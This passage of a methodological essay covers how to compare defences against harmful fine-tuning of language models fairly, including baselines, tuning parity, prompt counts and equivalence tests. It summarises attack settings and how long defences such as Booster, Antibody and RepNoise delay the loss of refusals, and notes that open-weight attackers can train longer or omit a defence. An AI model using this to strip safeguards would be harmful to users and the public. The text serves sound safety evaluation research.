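A model that is still safe tends to refuse harmful requests, so harmful examples get small weights. In a batch of two examples with scores of 2 and −1, the weights would be 0.95 and 0.05. Because the weights always sum to one, the method shifts learning from some examples to others rather than simply shrinking the update.

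When a fifth of the examples in the mathematics data were harmful, the harmful-response rate was 1.2% with Antibody and 23.9% with plain fine-tuning. Antibody's task accuracy was also higher (15.1% against 10.9%), so learning less can't explain its lower harmful-response rate. The main part of the safety training, used alone, lowered the rate only to 13.0%. Adding the weights lowered it to 4.4%, and then adding a refusal loss to the safety training lowered it to 1.2%.

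Antibody's rate stayed below 10% when the researchers trained for up to 100 epochs, while Booster's rose sharply. But Antibody's rate did climb at the highest learning rate they tried, and it was 24.2% after 100 epochs on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. So Antibody resists longer training well on some data, but the evidence doesn't show that its rate levels off at a low value in general.

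### When a delay is worth having

Delaying the loss of safety is useful if training stops before the delay ends. A provider that sells fine-tuning can limit the examples, epochs and learning rate that a customer may use, so its defence only has to hold up to those limits. With a limit of 500 examples, Booster's 1.6% would be a good result. The limits would have to cover a customer's successive jobs on the same model combined, since several short jobs could otherwise add up to a long run.

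Since such a provider could also lower the learning rate, a defence is worth using only if it delays harm more than it delays the user's task. RepNoise does this within its range. After training on the five harmless tasks, a further harmful attack raised undefended models to harmfulness scores between 0.55 and 0.75, while RepNoise models scored between 0.00 and 0.27.

Developers who fine-tune their own models are in a similar position because they choose when to stop training. If a model learns its task in one epoch, the return of misalignment under BLOCK-EM with longer training may not matter to them.

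The case is weaker for a model with public weights. Zloczower and colleagues stress that the defender acts once, before release, while an attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. An attacker can also leave out SBR's penalty or Antibody's weights. Rosati and colleagues define a viable defence as one that makes the attack take more training steps than the attacker can carry out. A very long delay would meet that definition, but having to use 50% more data would deter few people.

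Delay could still protect users who don't want to remove a model's safeguards and who stop training once it has learned their task, but that benefit needs to be tested separately. After harmless training on Alpaca, a model defended by a version of RepNoise with different settings rose from 1.16 to 2.13 on a five-point harm scale, while the undefended model rose from 1.02 to 1.68.

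## What would a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison uses the same search for good settings and the same rule for choosing a checkpoint for both plain fine-tuning and the new defence. It also tests both on the same prompts, with enough of them to detect the claimed gain. Researchers must also decide whether to match the two runs on training steps, computation or task performance, because this choice may change whether the defence looks good.

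### What to hold equal

| Held equal | Question | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on the user's task | Does the method add anything to this run? | How much the model learns from each step |
| Total computation, tuning included | Is the method worth its cost? | Steps, data and task performance |
| Task performance | Is the model safer for the same usefulness? | How the model reached that score |

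A step-matched comparison is the easiest to run. Both models train on the user's task for the same number of steps, say 1,000, with the same batch size and learning rates. If the defended model ends up safer, the method had some effect on safety, but a penalty that merely shrinks every update would also have one.

Fraser and colleagues advise changing one variable at a time. In their own experiments, they cut Alpaca to 14,624 examples, the size of Dolly, so that training on either dataset took the same number of steps. The datasets still differed in the amount of text. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, which suggests that Dolly had about 2.2 times as many tokens.

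They also ran a control that keeps the training steps but removes most of the new content. They had Llama-3.2-1B answer the questions in each dataset, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. This left the model far less harmful than training on the original answers did, so the training steps alone do not cause most of the damage. The same control would suit any defence that rewrites the user's training answers, since the rewriting may leave the model less to learn.

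A compute-matched comparison gives plain fine-tuning the same total compute as the defence. If a defence doubles the time per step and its developers tried eight settings, they used as much compute as 16 plain runs. Researchers could use that compute to search over learning rates and warm-ups for plain fine-tuning, or to train on more safety examples.

A task-matched comparison is closest to what a user wants to know. Researchers pick a target, such as 60% accuracy, and compare the harmful-response rates of models that reach it.

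*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) similarly recommends that researchers fix either the budget or the success rate of jailbreak attacks, because results that fix neither are hard to interpret unless one attack is better in every respect.

### The trap in matching task performance

Researchers can set the number of steps, but task performance is a result of training, and the defence itself changes it. Choosing models by that result can therefore mislead. Here is an example with invented numbers:

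| Model | Task accuracy | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, epoch 1 | 60% | 12% |
| Plain fine-tuning, epoch 5 | 68% | 6% |
| Defence, epoch 5 | 60% | 8% |

At 60% accuracy, the defended model is four points safer than the plain model. But the plain model from epoch 5 is safer and more accurate than the defended model, so a user has no reason to choose the defence. Matching at 60% compared the defence with the plain model near its most harmful point. This could easily happen in practice, because Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm often peaked early while accuracy kept rising.

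Models with equal scores can also differ in skill. A defended model that refuses a tenth of all mathematics problems and solves two-thirds of the rest has an accuracy of 60%. A plain model with the same accuracy answers every problem and solves 60% of them, so it has learned less mathematics and has probably trained for less time. Comparing the two is fair for a user who cares only about the final score, but it does little to explain why one model is safer.

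Researchers should also report how many runs reached the target. If a defence reaches a 60% target with only two of five random seeds, the average over those two runs doesn't show that the other three missed it.

The task score may be too noisy for a close match. *Antibody* used 105 instructions for its AlpacaEval test. With that many instructions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the true scores of two models with the same measured score could easily differ by several points.

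*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser form of task matching. It is a shared benchmark that measures how well open models keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning and other tampering. For each model and attack, an automated search tries 40 settings. The search keeps the most harmful result among those that lower the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth.

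Limiting how far an attack may lower a model's capability score is useful, because the most harmful attack settings can otherwise wreck the model. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%. But the limit is relative to each model's starting score. Llama-3-8B scored about 45% without a defence and 18% with TAR, so the attacked models had to stay above roughly 41% and 16%. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but part of that gain may come from the TAR model being much less capable to begin with.

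Researchers can avoid relying on one matched point by plotting the whole trade-off. They would train each method at several learning rates, save checkpoints, and plot harm against task performance. For every level of task performance, they would then find the lowest harm each method achieves at that level or above. In the invented example, this would show that the plain model from epoch 5 beats the defence.

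Such a plot can also show whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a 20% drop in the MMLU-Pro score instead of 10%, the attacks became more harmful, especially on two of the small Qwen3 models. But the lowest points on a curve are partly due to luck. Every method therefore needs the same number of points, and researchers should retest the best points on fresh prompts.

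### A filter that deletes a fifth of the data

Suppose a filter deletes 2,000 of 10,000 examples. At a batch size of 40, four epochs take 1,000 steps on the full dataset but only 800 on the remaining 8,000 examples. A fifth epoch on the filtered data adds the missing 200 steps.

Five kinds of run can then separate the possible causes of a safety gain. The harmful-response rates below are invented. They describe a good filter on one dataset and a weak filter on another:

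| Training data | Epochs | Steps | Harm, good filter | Harm, weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 30% | 30% |
| Random 8,000 | 4 | 800 | 26% | 16% |
| Filtered 8,000 | 4 | 800 | 14% | 14% |
| Random 8,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 29% | 28% |
| Filtered 8,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 18% | 26% |

Subtracting one row from another gives the effect of each change, in percentage points:

| What changes | Rows compared | Good filter | Weak filter |
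|---|---|---|---|
| Which examples remain | Random and filtered, 800 steps | 12 | 2 |
| How many steps | Random, 1,000 and 800 steps | 3 | 12 |
| How many examples remain | All and random, 1,000 steps | 1 | 2 |
| Everything together | All, and filtered at 800 steps | 16 | 16 |

A paper that compared each filter only with the full dataset would report a 16-point gain for both. With the good filter, 12 of those points come from choosing the right examples, while with the weak filter, 12 come from shorter training. A provider could therefore get most of the weak filter's benefit by deleting examples at random or stopping training sooner.

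The filtered run with five epochs tests whether the benefit of choosing the examples depends on the length of training. With the good filter, choosing them improves the result by 12 points at 800 steps and 11 at 1,000, so the benefit hardly changes. If the two figures were far apart, the researchers would need to report both.

Each run needs its own full learning-rate schedule, and all the schedules should end at the same value. The extra epoch also repeats each remaining example once more, so the measured effect of having fewer examples includes the effect of that repetition.

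A fair comparison should also control for answer length, because a filter that tends to remove long answers removes more text than deleting the same number of examples at random. Researchers can do this by grouping the examples by length and randomly deleting as many from each group as the filter did.

The erratic results of random deletion in the experiment by Chen and colleagues suggest that one random subset is not enough. Several subsets, each with its own training seed, would show how much the result varies. Several placebo prompts would do the same for inoculation prompting.

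### Equal tuning and one selection rule

Some developers do tune the defences they compare against their own. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which proposes the defence PATCHER, describes a search over eight settings for Vaccine and 16 for Booster, but uses the official recipe for TAR. The search selected a disturbance of size 20 for Vaccine, ten times the value that Entesari and Fazlyab had copied from the original paper. The models and data differ, but a tenfold gap shows that a value copied from another paper can be unreliable. Equal treatment would also have required a search for TAR and plain fine-tuning.

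Trying more settings for one method than for another can make it look safer even when the two are equally good, because the lowest of many noisy scores tends to fall further below the true rate than the lowest of a few. If every setting has a true harmful-response rate of 6% and is tested on 500 prompts, with independent errors, the best of four settings will score about 4.9% on average and the best of 40 about 3.7%.

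Hossain and colleagues show how to tune defences and attacks without favouring either. They searched 40 settings of a weakened attack (at most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data) to find the one that did the most damage to the undefended model. They tuned each defence against that attack, then searched again for the best attack on the defended model. The second search matters because a defence may block only the attack its developers tuned it against.

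In one case, tuning made a large difference, lowering Booster's harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Anyone who used Booster's default settings as a baseline there would have greatly underestimated it. But against full-strength fine-tuning, both tuned and untuned defences ended at 0.82 or higher.

They chose the settings for a defence that left the model least harmful after the attack, a rule that would favour a defence that blocks all learning. When the aim is to protect ordinary users, the rule should start from task performance, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose. For example, researchers could take all settings within one point of a method's best task score and choose the one that leaves the model least harmful. Applying the same rule to every method, including plain fine-tuning, matters more than the exact rule chosen.

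A rule that uses safety scores needs its own safety prompts, separate from those in the final test. Beyer and colleagues suggest that new benchmarks include a small fixed set for development alongside the full set for main results. They also warn against test prompts that overlap with the training data. A model trained against attacks on one dataset's prompts looks more robust on that dataset than it really is, so a defence's safety examples and its test prompts should come from different sources.

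### How many test prompts?

The number depends on the difference a study is meant to detect. If two models have true harmful-response rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of prompts needed per model is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. The other constant, $z_\beta$, is 0.84 for a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. To tell 5% from 3%,

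$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.0291)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}500$$

The formula is a special case of one in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which also covers paired prompts. Two models that answer the same prompts tend to fail on the same ones, and comparing them prompt by prompt removes that shared variation. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their results, the bracket in the formula shrinks by

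$$2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If the two models' failures on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, about 770 prompts are enough to tell a 5% failure rate from a 3% one. On average, the more harmful model alone would fail on about 23 of those prompts, and the safer one alone on about eight. Prompts on which both models behave the same way don't help to tell them apart.

| True rates | Prompts per model, unpaired | Prompts, paired with a correlation of 0.5 |
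|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 150 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 230 |
| 5% and 3% | 1,500 | 770 |
| 5% and 4% | 6,700 | 3,400 |

According to Beyer and colleagues, common safety datasets have only 100 to 500 prompts. *Antibody* used 699. In an unpaired comparison of just two models on 699 prompts, a starting rate of 5% would need to drop to about 2.2% for the same 80% chance of detection.

Larger pools of prompts exist. Zloczower and colleagues drew their 1,000 requests from 18,189 unsafe prompts in the BeaverTails test data. They used the same 1,000 at every checkpoint, which allows paired comparisons without extra testing.

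Rewording the same requests adds less information than the number of prompts suggests. If a test has 300 requests in five versions each, and a model always responds the same way to all five, the 1,500 prompts carry no more information than 300. Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correction tripled the standard error.

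Sampling several answers to each prompt also reduces the variance. In one of Miller's examples, going from one answer to two reduces it by a third, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of prompts. A single answer can mislead, as Fraser and colleagues found when the same fine-tuned Llama model refused a request for racist insults once and wrote them another time.

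Testing on more prompts can't correct for bias in the model that judges the answers. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judge models on more than five million answers and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. They recommend reporting results from at least two judges and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new defence.

A hand check of 100 judgements catches serious failures, such as a judge that marks one-letter answers as harmful. But it can't confirm a gain of two points, because even if all 100 are correct, the judge's true error rate could be as high as 3%.

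### How many training runs?

The calculations so far compare two particular models. A claim about two methods also has to allow for variation between training runs.

Fraser and colleagues measured this variation with five random seeds per set-up. The harmfulness score varied most for Llama-3.2-1B after four epochs on Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. Every model faced the same 440 prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the range, although random variation in the answers may have added to it.

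A range of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation $s$ of roughly four points. With $k$ runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is then at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

That is about 5.5 points with one run per method and 2.4 points with five, however many prompts the test has. Most set-ups varied less than this one, and the variation may be smaller when harmful answers are rare, but researchers can't measure it with only one run per method.

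Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs on five models against five runs on one model when the budget is tight. Single runs on many models can show that a method helps on average, if the researchers treat each model as one observation and don't draw conclusions about individual models.

### Claims of no difference

When a trivial baseline and a defence score about the same, showing that they are equally safe requires an equivalence test, because the lack of a significant difference isn't enough to show it.

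Researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant. They then use two one-sided tests (TOST) to check that the true difference is neither above the margin nor below its negative. In practice, they check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between those two limits.

In Kim and colleagues' comparison on Llama-2, for example, tuning led to 24 harmful answers and safety data led to 25. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 2.4 percentage points in favour of tuning to 2.0 in favour of safety data. This supports equivalence within a margin of three points, but not within two.

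The equivalence margin has to be small relative to the rates or effects being compared. With a margin of three points, a model that gives harmful answers 2% of the time would count as equivalent to one that gives them 5% of the time, even though it gives less than half as many. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* used a three-point margin, so the effect of the strongest inoculation prompts could have differed by almost half between models and still counted as equivalent, although the measured effects were much closer.

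Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If both models have a true rate of 5%, a test needs about 2,000 unpaired prompts per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the rates are within two points of each other. With paired prompts and a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 1,000. A provider that only wants to know whether a baseline is at least two points worse than a defence can use a one-sided test, which needs about 1,500 unpaired prompts per model.

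### What to report

Existing proposals agree on much of this. Miller wants papers to report standard errors next to every score, along with paired differences and correlations. Fraser and colleagues want papers to report all the settings for training and generating answers, and to repeat measurements wherever possible. Beyer and colleagues add that papers on defences should always report how often the model refuses harmless requests.

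None of their recommendations include a lower learning rate, an earlier checkpoint or a random subset as a control. A paper could follow all of them and still credit a method with a gain that came from less training. A paper on a fine-tuning defence should also report the number of settings tried for each method, the rule for choosing among them, the number of steps and tokens each model trained on, and results for the trivial baseline that shares the method's side effects.

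### Objections

The most obvious objection is cost. The filter example needs five kinds of run, so five seeds of each would make 25 runs. These would cost about $440 to $950 for datasets of around 15,000 examples, at the prices Fraser and colleagues paid for GPT-4o-mini in 2025. A large model would cost much more, but most papers on fine-tuning defences use small ones.

Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small test sets make research faster and more accessible, especially when an attack needs hundreds of thousands of queries per prompt. That argument is weaker for most fine-tuning defences, because researchers usually test them with direct requests that need only one answer each. Large effects also take few prompts to confirm. Telling 30% from 12% takes about 80 prompts per model, so researchers can begin with a small test and run the full one only if the method beats its trivial baseline.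 Beyer and colleagues warn that with such a system, people may come to accept the small test as sufficient.

Shared benchmarks can reduce the work each paper must do to make a fair comparison. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports new tests of published attacks and defences on common models and tasks where possible, because the original papers differ too much to compare. A benchmark could also publish tuned curves for plain fine-tuning, so that new papers would not have to produce their own.

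Random errors tend to cancel out over many papers, but errors from settings that always favour the newest method do not. In adversarial training, such settings helped sustain several years of apparent progress until someone tried an earlier checkpoint. This is a reason to doubt a possibility that Beyer and colleagues also raise, that unfair comparisons matter little because machine learning has often progressed despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved quickly even though researchers criticised the standard metrics.

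Another objection is that some trivial baselines are unavailable in practice. Early stopping needs saved checkpoints, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service kept only the last three when Fraser and colleagues used it. Choosing a checkpoint based on safety also needs harmful test requests and a judge, which a customer may not have.

An early checkpoint can show researchers that a defence works by slowing training, even if no customer could obtain that checkpoint. For a practical recommendation, though, the baseline should have the same information as the defence. If the defence needs no safety data, the baseline could be fine-tuning with a lower learning rate, chosen by task score alone. If the defence trains on safety examples, the baseline could use the same examples to choose a checkpoint from plain fine-tuning.

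Finally, a method that works without tuning may be worth having even if careful tuning can match it, because many users accept the default settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that plain fine-tuning has harmful-response rates of 4%, 9%, 18% and 30% at four learning rates, and a defence has 5%, 6%, 7% and 8%. Plain fine-tuning's rate is one percentage point lower when both use their best setting, but the defence is much safer for someone who picks a learning rate carelessly.

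Researchers can test this advantage by choosing one setting for each method on a few development tasks, applying it unchanged to new tasks and models, and reporting both the average and the worst result. Plain fine-tuning should use a low learning rate as its fixed setting. Booster's results on Qwen3-8B suggest that some defences would fail this test because they need careful tuning themselves.
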